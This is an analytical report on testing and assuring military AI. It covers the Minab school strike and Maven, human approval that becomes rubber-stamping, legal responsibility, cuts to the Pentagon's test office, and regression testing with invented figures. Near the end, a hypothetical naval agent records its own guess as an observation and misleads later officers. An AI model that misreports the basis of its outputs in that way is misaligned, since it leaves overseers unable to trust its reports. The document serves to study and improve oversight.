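AI was part of the process, but nobody has shown that it picked the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction and reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack. According to NDTV's summary, the site entered Maven under its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some personnel relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

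It is unclear why the users expected that. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right, the users trusted the system to make a check that Palantir had not promised. A stated limit, such as "does not check the age of intelligence", might have corrected their expectation. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

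The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. The Decoder describes Claude as embedded in Maven when Maven suggested the first day's targets. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude handled the Minab file.

Albergotti's sources said in March that people were to blame because they failed to notice the changes in the pictures or update the database. This fits the later reports about Maven. People made the original mistake, and others then assumed that software would catch it.

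CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform did warn users to re-verify old intelligence, but the warnings were ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Perhaps the warnings appeared in one system while staff expected them from another, or commanders dismissed warnings that the staff never saw. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already had a safeguard, but it was too easy to override. A stronger safeguard would keep an old record off the strike list until someone attached a recent picture and signed for it.

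The Pentagon's own findings could settle this, but it had not released them by mid-October. An official said then that the investigation was ongoing, though others said it had been nearly complete for months. Top officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the requirement would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing.

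The secrecy may also have slowed the military's own failure analysis. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*, nobody had begun the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a significant strike as of early July. The sources also said Central Command had restricted findings that might help other commanders avoid a similar mistake. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the intelligence review.

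### Whether a person who approves is a safeguard

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the "erosion of meaningful human control" among its concerns. Witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or a supplier. Their testimony is informed criticism, but the inquiry into Minab remains the better source on what happened there.

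Like Pfaff, Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that people who only monitor a machine lose concentration and skill. He calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure".

His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Since the messages rarely mattered, operators learned to press the key dozens or hundreds of times a day. When serious software faults caused real malfunctions, they pressed P again. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

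An analyst with 587 alerts, about five in six of them false, may learn to dismiss alerts without checking them. An officer who reviews a carefully prepared target list may also stop checking, because nearly every proposal is right.

Dickerson goes further and claims that an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight, because it creates confidence without control. Whether it is worse depends on how other people respond to the oversight. In a hypothetical campaign, analysts propose 1,000 targets, of which 10 are mistakes, and a hurried reviewer catches 2 of them, leaving 8. But if the analysts check less carefully because they know a reviewer will follow, they might let 15 mistakes through. If the reviewer then catches 3, 12 remain, which is more than the 10 there would have been without a reviewer.

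One reply is to have the person make a judgment before seeing the machine's answer. A reviewer could get a recent, unlabeled picture of each site and write down what the building is. Someone who saw a football pitch and painted walls in Minab would have had good reason to write "school". At five minutes each, 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, so ten reviewers could finish in a little over eight hours each. The five minutes is a guess, and some sites would need far longer. Still, a basic check of this kind seems to have been feasible even for a very large campaign, provided that recent pictures were available.

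Another option is to slow down. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify for planned targets than for those that forces find during combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a delay might have let mobile launchers escape. But a fixed compound would still have been there the next day, so planners could have struck recently verified targets first and delayed strikes on those with old records.

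Where neither is possible, commanders can restrict how the system is used. A crew with four seconds to stop an incoming drone can't weigh each shot, so people have to decide beforehand whether to switch the system on, in which area and against what. If that area contains airliners or friendly aircraft that the system can't reliably tell apart from drones, commanders may have to leave it off.

Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes rules that limit autonomy and require human verification of lethal actions, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The boards would help other units learn from a case like Minab. Mandatory verification addresses Dickerson's concern only if the rule states what the person must examine, because otherwise they could comply with just another click.

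The near-boarding of the Chinese ship shows that human review can work. Officials had time to look into the report's source and the power to stop the operation. They may also have been lucky, since CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

### When a commander relies on an opaque system

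Lawyers distinguish between whether a state may issue a system and whether a particular attack with it is lawful. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, mainly addresses the first question in his article for the Lieber Institute. He adds that commanders usually assume an issued system is lawful, but that this assumption holds only when the system is used within the constraints in the document describing its intended use.

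A limits sheet has legal weight because weapons reviewers consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use a weapon. Boothby says that a change in those circumstances calls for further legal advice. If a state had approved the vehicle model only for searching, a commander who used it to check that an area was free of civilians could not rely on that approval.

Boothby leaves open whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how a system reached its answers. Such a system might have been right for the wrong reasons, like a model that looks for tyre tracks, and could fail disastrously later. He suggests that states may need to set trustworthiness thresholds based on how a system is used and the consequences of failure. For a decision to use nuclear weapons, he thinks the required score might be ten out of ten. No finite test can establish perfect reliability,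 so in practice that threshold would exclude an opaque system.

He also considers the reply that people make mistakes too. He suggests that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's error, which may be impossible with AI. But institutions can prevent such learning even when much of the error was human, as Minab shows.

Whether a particular attack is lawful depends on what its planners knew and checked. Just Security explains that the law requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

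Test results affect whether a belief was reasonable. In the invented example, only 16 percent of the vehicle model's alerts are right when targets are rare. A commander who had seen that figure and fired on an alert alone could hardly call the belief reasonable. A commander who also had an independent radar track and a recent picture would have a much better case, even if the strike turned out to be a mistake.

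Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the Minab strike with the duty to verify, because the target was fixed and public pictures showed its civilian use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security adds that responsibility for verification cannot pass to an algorithm.

Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. Just Security argues that the charge of intentionally attacking a civilian object requires intent and knowledge, and that an outdated database entry does not establish them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that the planners intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. A UN-backed fact-finding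 mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

CNN's report about the warnings could matter to command responsibility, which, according to Just Security, is unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders of the wrong classification. A general warning that much of the intelligence on Iran was old would probably not be specific enough. A warning attached to the Minab record would be much more serious, particularly if a named officer had dismissed it.

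For individuals, Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law the more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. But the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so an officer who approved an unchecked target could be charged, but not a civilian official who set the pace or cut the review staff, or an employee of the company that supplied the software.

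## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough to field

Someone has to decide whether the brigade should have the vehicle model before an officer can decide whether to act on its alerts. In the invented example, a division commander receives a request to give the original model to the brigade's drone analysts for the winter, along with a file containing the test results, the failure analysis and the limits sheet.

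The commander should read the request first, because a recall of 92 percent may be ample for one use and dangerous for another. The commander should then assume that every result in the file is true and ask whether granting the request could still be a mistake. If it could, the file is incomplete, however good the tests were. The commander should check the results themselves only after this, starting with the unrepaired failures.

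The commander also has to compare the model with what the analysts would do without it. If the commander refuses the request, the analysts will have to search for vehicles by eye, and they miss some too.

### An assurance case for the vehicle model

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. Suppose the test team claims that, until 31 March, analysts who follow the limits sheet will find more military vehicles in clear weather with the model than without it, and that the model will not mislead them in snow. The team divides the claim into three parts (all figures are invented).

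| Part of the claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The drones carry the version that the testers tested | The fingerprint of the model file matches on all 12 drones | Any change to the file would change the fingerprint |
| The model will not mislead analysts in snow | The boxes disappeared on all 60 test flights into snow | The flights covered both falling and lying snow, with the same drones and software |
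| Analysts will find more vehicles in clear weather with the model | The model found 736 of 800 vehicles, or 92 percent | A model that finds most vehicles will help analysts find more |

The first two parts hold up fairly well. If the flights were independent, 60 successes rule out a failure rate above about 5 percent per flight. The analysts have also learned to search by eye in snow.

The third part fails, although its evidence is the best in the file. The testers used a large sample of pictures that the developers had never seen, but they tested the model alone, and the claim is about analysts who use it. The commander could accept every number in the file and still issue a tool that makes analysts worse at finding vehicles. Analysts who already find 95 percent of vehicles by eye have little to gain, and the model's boxes may draw their attention away from the rest of the picture. In the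 snow trial, analysts found fewer vehicles with the model than without it.

The team could narrow the claim to the model's own recall, but the narrower claim would not justify the request. The team therefore needs a trial with users in clear weather. Suppose two similar groups each search pictures containing 200 vehicles, and the group without the model finds 160 while the group with it finds 186. The gain is 13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 20 points if each vehicle is treated as an independent observation. This result would provide evidence that matches the third part.

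### Two frameworks for the whole file

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, want programmes to build the approval of military AI around cases like this. Most of them worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Every system would have the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. Developers would work through three phases:

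1. They prepare by describing the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and write down what evidence each needs, who will review it and how they will monitor the system once it is in use.
2. They establish assurance by testing, making repairs and checking that the repairs work. They repeat this until the people named in the plan accept the case.
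3. They maintain assurance by monitoring the fielded system and reassessing it when something important changes.

Writing down the required evidence in advance makes it harder to relax the standard after a disappointing test. Had this been done for the vehicle model, someone would probably have noticed the missing user trial before anyone photographed 800 vehicles.

A single argument can also reveal risks that separate specialist reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without asking whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously.

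The framework has no pass marks, however. Each organisation chooses its own test methods and assigns roles, and developers are expected to set the criteria by which others will express their confidence. A developer who is behind schedule has a reason to choose easy criteria. Kapusta and colleagues expect that clearer requirements will speed up fielding, but they report no trial on a real programme and acknowledge that practical use needs more detail.

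S. Tucker Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University start from a different problem in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. American programmes often rate new technology on a nine-level readiness scale, where level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. An image model could reach that level on a clear day and still fail in fog. Browne and Bailey would add five criteria:

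- Alignment asks whether the system's behaviour stays within the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders set.
- Justified confidence asks for test results across varied and difficult conditions, including work with real users.
- Governance asks who is accountable, who controls changes to the model, and how anyone can stop it.
- Data readiness asks whether the training and test data represent the mission.
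- Human readiness asks whether operators and commanders have the training and procedures to use the system.

A model must meet a minimum standard on every criterion, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Suppose assessors rate the vehicle model from 1 to 5 and give it 5 for everything except data readiness for winter, where it gets 1 because few of its training pictures show snow. Its average is high, at 4.2, but it fails the data standard for winter use.

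When a system fails a gate, Browne and Bailey would let commanders field it with the known shortfall if the need is urgent, or restrict it with a caveat such as "do not use in X condition". But they think some shortfalls, perhaps in alignment or confidence, should stop deployment until someone corrects them.

They claim to show that their framework is feasible, but their evidence is that tools for each criterion already exist. They recommend pilot programmes but do not report any. They also do not set the minimum standards, and "aligned enough" would be hard to score consistently. The five criteria are most useful for checking what an assurance case has left out. Nobody has yet shown that either framework would help a commander make better decisions than an ordinary test report would.

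### Who tests, who judges and who decides

Developers test a model to improve it. Independent testers then measure how well the finished version works. A reviewer who took no part in development or testing judges whether the results support the claim, and a commander or acquisition official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The reviewer's job is easy to overlook. In the vehicle file, the testers could vouch for the figure of 736 out of 800, but the claim was about analysts, and someone else had to notice the mismatch.

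Separating these jobs matters because companies want to sell their product and programme managers want to deliver on time, which can lead even honest people to favour good news. Suppose the model makes no difference to analysts, and its developer runs five user trials. If each has a 1 in 40 chance of showing a clear improvement by luck, there is a 12 percent chance that at least one does. A developer who puts only the best trial in the file can mislead the commander even if every number in it is accurate.

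For this reason, Browne and Bailey want an independent team to assess readiness. Testers are not really independent if the programme manager can dismiss them or withhold their report, even if they work in a separate office. They also need enough access and expertise to find faults that the developers missed.

Testers who arrive only at the end may understand the system poorly and find problems when repairs are expensive. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that programme offices talk with testers and operators early and keep revising performance measures with them. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts use AI, so that testers do not overlook a learned component. Early contact could make testers reluctant to criticise a design they helped shape, but a programme can reduce that risk by having one group advise the developers and another score the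 final test.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983. In a letter published in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of the armed services committees link the office's creation to rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The office's director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a programme manager cannot keep a bad result from them.

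On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. He said this work hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support, though the office could ask to have it restored after 60 days.

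The size of the cut depends on what one counts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff beforehand, so the new total of 45 was a cut of about half. The lawmakers' letter, citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. But the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026, so by then the office had recovered about a quarter of the posts it lost.

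Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post outside the front office, a rough measure of workload, rose from 3.7 before the staff cut to 7.5 just after it. Added posts would have brought it down to 4.6 in January 2026 if the list had stayed at 173. With the old list of 265, the January figure would have been 7.0.

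GAO found that the changes streamlined some of the office's work but reduced its capacity for oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in areas where they lacked expertise. The loss of contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers warned that weapons could reach soldiers with undocumented operational shortfalls.

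These officers would benefit from a larger office, and the audit does not identify a weapon that failed because of the cut. Their warning is still plausible, because an office that examines fewer programmes in less depth will probably find fewer faults. The effect may go unnoticed for years, because faults the office misses will not appear in its records.

The officers also worried that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using a faster acquisition route, the middle tier. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the oversight list in February 2026. The lawmakers add that the office's unclassified annual reports were all gone from its website by 31 July. They asked the Pentagon to reverse the cuts and restore the reports.

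### The case for speed

Hegseth argues for faster fielding in a strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He thinks commercial models improve too quickly for soldiers to rely on versions that are months or years old. He wants small teams to give operators systems, gather feedback within days and issue updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

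Two of Hegseth's orders affect testing. The first requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange deliveries so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this ability a primary criterion for buying models. The second creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". In remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers in testing and several other areas "operational risks".

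The board cannot waive a test that Congress has required by law. But much of the detailed practice of testing learned models is in the department's own manuals, including the rule that keeps independent test pictures from the developers. The board's power appears broad enough to waive that rule.

The argument for speed is partly right, because analysts may miss vehicles while the commander waits for evidence. Suppose the clear-weather trial with users would take three weeks, during which the brigade has to search for 300 vehicles. If the model raises the share that analysts find by 13 percentage points, waiting means they miss 39 vehicles they would have found with it. If it lowers the share by 8 points, as it did in snow, fielding it immediately means they miss 24 they would have found without it. Without the trial results, the commander should field the model if the chance that it helps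 is above 24/(24 + 39), or 38 percent, provided that every missed vehicle matters equally.

The same reasoning leads to a different answer for gunners who want to check for friendly vehicles. One mistake there could kill a crew, so speed is a much weaker argument for a safety check than for a search aid.

The commander could also issue the model to half the analysts, chosen at random, and compare the two groups. Field use would then supply the missing evidence, as long as someone later establishes where the vehicles were. Hegseth's call for continuous field experiments fits this approach well, but his measures of success may not. He orders the office to track deployment speed, usage and effects on the mission, and wants the last two to guide most decisions on future funding. Usage has the same weakness as adoption, the measure Plummer favours, so the useful evidence would have to come from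 mission effects.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gives testing a more prominent place. It makes assurance one of four pillars of policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires agencies to test and evaluate AI systems and ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The robustness requirement is demanding because the definition includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. The vehicle model would not meet that standard in snow, even with a sound rule against using it there.

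The memorandum required the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never be able to judge them.

### Whether testing has kept up

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that the Pentagon removed barriers to adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The article supports much of the barrier removal, with good reason, because certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, far too long for models that change every few weeks. But it concludes that the board's waivers cannot solve the capacity problem, since they do not supply testers, computing power or data.

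The strongest evidence concerns staffing and test methods. The AI assurance team lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. The operational test office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, according to the article, and the department relies on benchmarks from suppliers. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies cleared to supply leading AI models for its most secret networks from one to eight, but did not increase its evaluation capacity to match.

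War on the Rocks also reports that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This weakens the claim that removing barriers is enough to speed up the work, though the article does not establish why the projects were late.

Other parts of the argument need more care. The article cites a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. It does not name the models, and a system that looks up military records could do much better or worse. The article also misattributes the requirement to deploy new models within a month to the June memorandum, when that target is in the January strategy. The memorandum does name officials to write test methods, but it does not specify who will test each system or commit specific funding.

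A 30-day target does not by itself rule out good testing. A prepared team could run thousands of stored questions through a new language model in a few days. Recruiting analysts, teaching them the new version and running a realistic trial would be much harder to fit into a month. Evaluators would need a standing pool of users and test data before each model arrived, and maintaining that pool requires the staff the department has been losing.

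GAO published further findings on 14 October. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon division that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

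The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Any serious test of a learned model should find some risks, so this is encouraging if the teams then dealt with them. It is more worrying that three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

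The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys and tests much of this software, became the Super Intelligence Office after an executive order in September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its head said that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported on 24 November that the office's website now named only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System. The renaming does not change any test requirements, but a commander who doubts a result needs to know whom to ask.

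### Questions that expose a weak file

A commander who has an hour with the file, and no training in statistics, can still ask:

1. If every test result is true, could the claim still be false?
2. Did the testers use this version, with users like ours, in the place and season where we will use it?
3. How many separate flights or exercises are behind each percentage?
4. Which trials did the team leave out of the file, and who chose?
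5. Which known failures remain, and who has accepted the risk from each?
6. Who could have stopped the testers from reporting a bad result?
7. Which requirements did anyone waive, and what would we have learned from meeting them?
8. What result would have led the team to recommend against fielding?

The team should be able to answer the last question from a document written before the tests. If it can't, a bad result might have changed only the wording of the request.

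## Testing again after updates, and testing AI agents

Suppose the test team answers these questions well, and the division commander approves the vehicle model until 31 March. The team tested one version of the model, with one type of camera and one group of analysts, against one enemy. If any of these changes during the winter, the test results may no longer apply to the system the brigade is using.

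### How evidence goes out of date

A model update is the easiest change to notice, because the new file's fingerprint doesn't match the approved one. The effects of a new camera are easier to miss. In the invented example, recall drops between 1,200 and 1,300 metres because vehicles seen from that height appear at a size that was rare in training. If a replacement camera has a wider view that makes vehicles look 20 percent smaller, they will reach that size at 960 metres, a height the limits sheet permits.

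The brigade gets no notice when the enemy changes its methods. After losing a few vehicles, the enemy may cover the rest with nets, and the analysts will see only that there are fewer alerts. The analysts can change too. In the clear-weather trial, analysts using the model found 186 of 200 vehicles, but after two months of dependable alerts they may look only where the model draws a box. Their results would then get worse even though no files or equipment had changed.

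### Which results survive a change

Some results remain valid after a change, so the team doesn't have to start again each time. This table covers three possible changes to the invented example.

| Evidence | New model version | New camera | New enemy nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in each kind of weather | Redo | Redo | Valid only for vehicles without nets |
| Independent test pictures | Reuse if the developers have never seen them | Replace | Add netted vehicles |
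| Analysts' results without the model | Still valid | Redo | Redo |
| Analysts' results with the model | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Boxes disappear in snow | Still valid if the snow check is separate from the model | Redo if the check uses the camera | Still valid |
| Severity of missing a friendly vehicle | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |

Testers have to repeat the trial of analysts with the model after every change, although it is among the most expensive tests. They may be tempted to just run the new version on the stored pictures and assume that the analysts will do as well as before. Comparing the two versions picture by picture can show how safe that assumption is.

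### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose the team runs the original model and the retrained version on the same 800 vehicles in clear weather. The original finds 736 and the retrained version finds 712, so recall falls from 92 to 89 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Retrained version finds it | Retrained version misses it |
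|---|---|---|
| Original finds it | 700 | 36 |
| Original misses it | 12 | 52 |

The two versions differ on only 48 vehicles. If neither were better, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any of those 48, and the difference between their numbers of correct answers would have a standard deviation of √48, or about 7. The actual difference is 24, more than three standard deviations, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the team had tested the versions on two separate sets of 800 vehicles, the same drop of 3 points would have been only about two standard deviations. Using the same pictures removes the variation caused by one set being harder than the other.

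The average also doesn't show which kinds of vehicle the retrained version newly misses. Suppose the 800 vehicles include 30 fuel lorries, of which the original version found 27 and the retrained version finds 9. Recall on fuel lorries has fallen from 90 to 30 percent, and they make up 18 of the 36 newly missed vehicles. A brigade trying to cut the enemy's fuel supply would be much worse off with the update.

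The team should therefore set a minimum recall for each important group as well as for the whole set, and rerun every picture the system is known to have failed on. But if the team compares 12 groups, each with a 5 percent chance of looking worse by luck, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will. When a group looks worse, the team should test it on new pictures before rejecting the update.

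The comparison also gives a rough limit on how much the update could worsen the analysts' results. The versions differ on 6 percent of vehicles, so if analysts respond in the same way whenever the boxes are the same, the update can change their results by at most 6 points. Their gain from using the model was 13 points, with an interval of about 6 to 20, so the gain with the new version should be at least 7 points, with an interval of about 0 to 14 before allowing for uncertainty in the 6 percent. That might justify using the update for a few weeks while the team repeats the trial, which is still needed because new false alarms could also change how analysts search.

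The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to identify the regression tests needed after each retraining and to record versions of both data and models. It also tells testers to automate regression tests as far as possible. Automation works well for tests on stored pictures, but the trial with analysts is still needed. Automation matters more if the department is to meet its target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release.

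### Monitoring, withdrawal and expiry dates

After fielding, the team no longer has correct labels to check the model against, and the number of alerts is a poor substitute. In the earlier example with 10,000 vehicles, the model raised 587 alerts, of which 92 were right. If it began to miss half of the military vehicles it used to find, it would still raise 541 alerts. A day with fewer vehicles could also explain that 8 percent drop.

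A better check is to park 20 of the brigade's own vehicles at recorded places each week and count how many the model finds. If recall is still 92 percent and misses are independent, the model will miss six or more vehicles in only about one week in 260, so the commander could withdraw it whenever that happens. This rule would have a 99 percent chance of detecting a fall in recall to 46 percent in the first week, but only about a one in five chance of detecting a fall to 80 percent, so the team should also add up the results over several weeks. The brigade's vehicles don't carry the enemy's newest nets, however, and only reports from the front or captured equipment can show how well the model detects vehicles under them.

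The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. Testers must also support monitoring that can raise an alarm, disconnect the system or return it to an earlier version. For the vehicle model, returning to the original version is safe only if the rest of the system is unchanged. If the drones have new cameras by then, nobody has tested the old model with them, and the analysts should search by eye.

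Automatic withdrawal is already possible for some kinds of fault. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that during a test of NGC2, the Army's new command platform, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. An image model that misses netted vehicles would be much harder to catch this way, because the software would be behaving normally.

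An expiry date on the approval guards against changes that no monitor detects. Suppose the commander guesses that there is a 5 percent chance each month of an important change that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such change is then 14 percent after three months and 46 percent after a year. If the commander will accept no more than a 15 percent chance, the approval should expire after three months. The 5 percent is only a guess, but by making it the commander has to give a reason for the date.

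When the approval expires, the drone's software can hide the boxes until someone renews the approval. Renewal should require new results, such as the last month's counts of parked vehicles and a short trial with the current analysts. If it requires only a signature, people will soon sign without checking anything.

### What the Pentagon's test rules leave out

The manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". It concentrates on supervised learning, the most mature area for operational testing, and is to be updated when procedures for the other types mature. It covers the vehicle model but not a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports. The chatbot is not exempt from testing, but the main set of rules for operational tests of AI gives testers no procedure for it.

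Public documents do not show that later guidance has closed the gap. The Department of Defense issued a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another on autonomous systems that September, but both advise on developmental testing, and a guidebook cannot widen a manual's scope. The department's developmental testing office says on an undated web page that its formally approved policy for AI "is not yet available" and refers readers to the guidebook.

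Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no revision of the manual between its release and April 2026. This is only weak evidence that the manual wasn't revised, because the log doesn't list its release either. President Trump's June memorandum required testing methods by 3 October. These might help, but officials may keep them secret.

### Why AI agents are harder to test

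An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. It may also remember earlier work and give parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. Most agents now run on language models, a form of generative AI, so the manual as issued in 2024 does not cover them.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods can support claims about AI agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, sorted them into four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

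| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each | An agent can combine steps and tools in ways that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to consult as it works |
| Specifiability | Connections to other systems are fixed before fielding | An agent may gain new tools, data feeds and subagents later |
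| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory changes while its software stays the same |
| Stability | The objective is fixed | An agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents receive one another's outputs, which testers never supplied |
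| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and step in quickly enough | Agents change, delegate and act faster than a person can follow |

The steps an agent takes matter as well as its final answer. An agent could produce a sound supply plan after reading files it had no authority to open, and a test that scored only the plan would pass the agent. The steps within one mission are also correlated, like 30 frames from one drone flight, so they count as far fewer independent trials than their number suggests.

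Some of the eight problems already affect ordinary models, including the vehicle model when the enemy adapts. Richard and colleagues inferred the effect of agents from the test methods and other research, without testing a military agent. They warn that secret programmes may have solutions that are not on the public record.

### A picture of the sea that changes its own evidence

In one of their scenarios, an agent keeps a shared map of ships for a naval task group. It combines reports from radar, aircraft, submarines and allies, and decides which sensors to query to fill gaps. When the watch changes, the next officer inherits the map and the agent's memory.

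The details below are invented, but they illustrate how the problem could arise:

1. Testers start the agent with an empty memory, and it correctly identifies 95 percent of ships.
2. A week into the mission, the agent receives one weak radar return and labels the contact a fishing boat.
3. It stores the label as if someone had observed the boat, so the next officer cannot tell that it was a guess.
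4. Since the contact now counts as identified, the agent directs the patrol aircraft's sensors elsewhere.
5. No new evidence arrives to correct the label, and a third officer plans a route past what is really a missile boat.

Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. The 95 percent also does not apply here, because the testers never tested the agent with a week of its own guesses in memory. Freezing the memory would keep the agent in the condition that was tested, but it would defeat the purpose of a map that carries over between watches.

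Testers could instead begin some trials with memories from one, seven and 30 days at sea, some with planted mistakes. Designers could make the agent attach a source and a time to each label and mark its guesses. The third officer would then see "fishing boat, inferred from one radar return six hours ago" and have a reason to send the aircraft back.

### Claims that tests may still support

Richard and colleagues do not think current evidence can support a broad claim that an agent is safe and effective in command and control. They propose ten narrower claims, which better methods might support.

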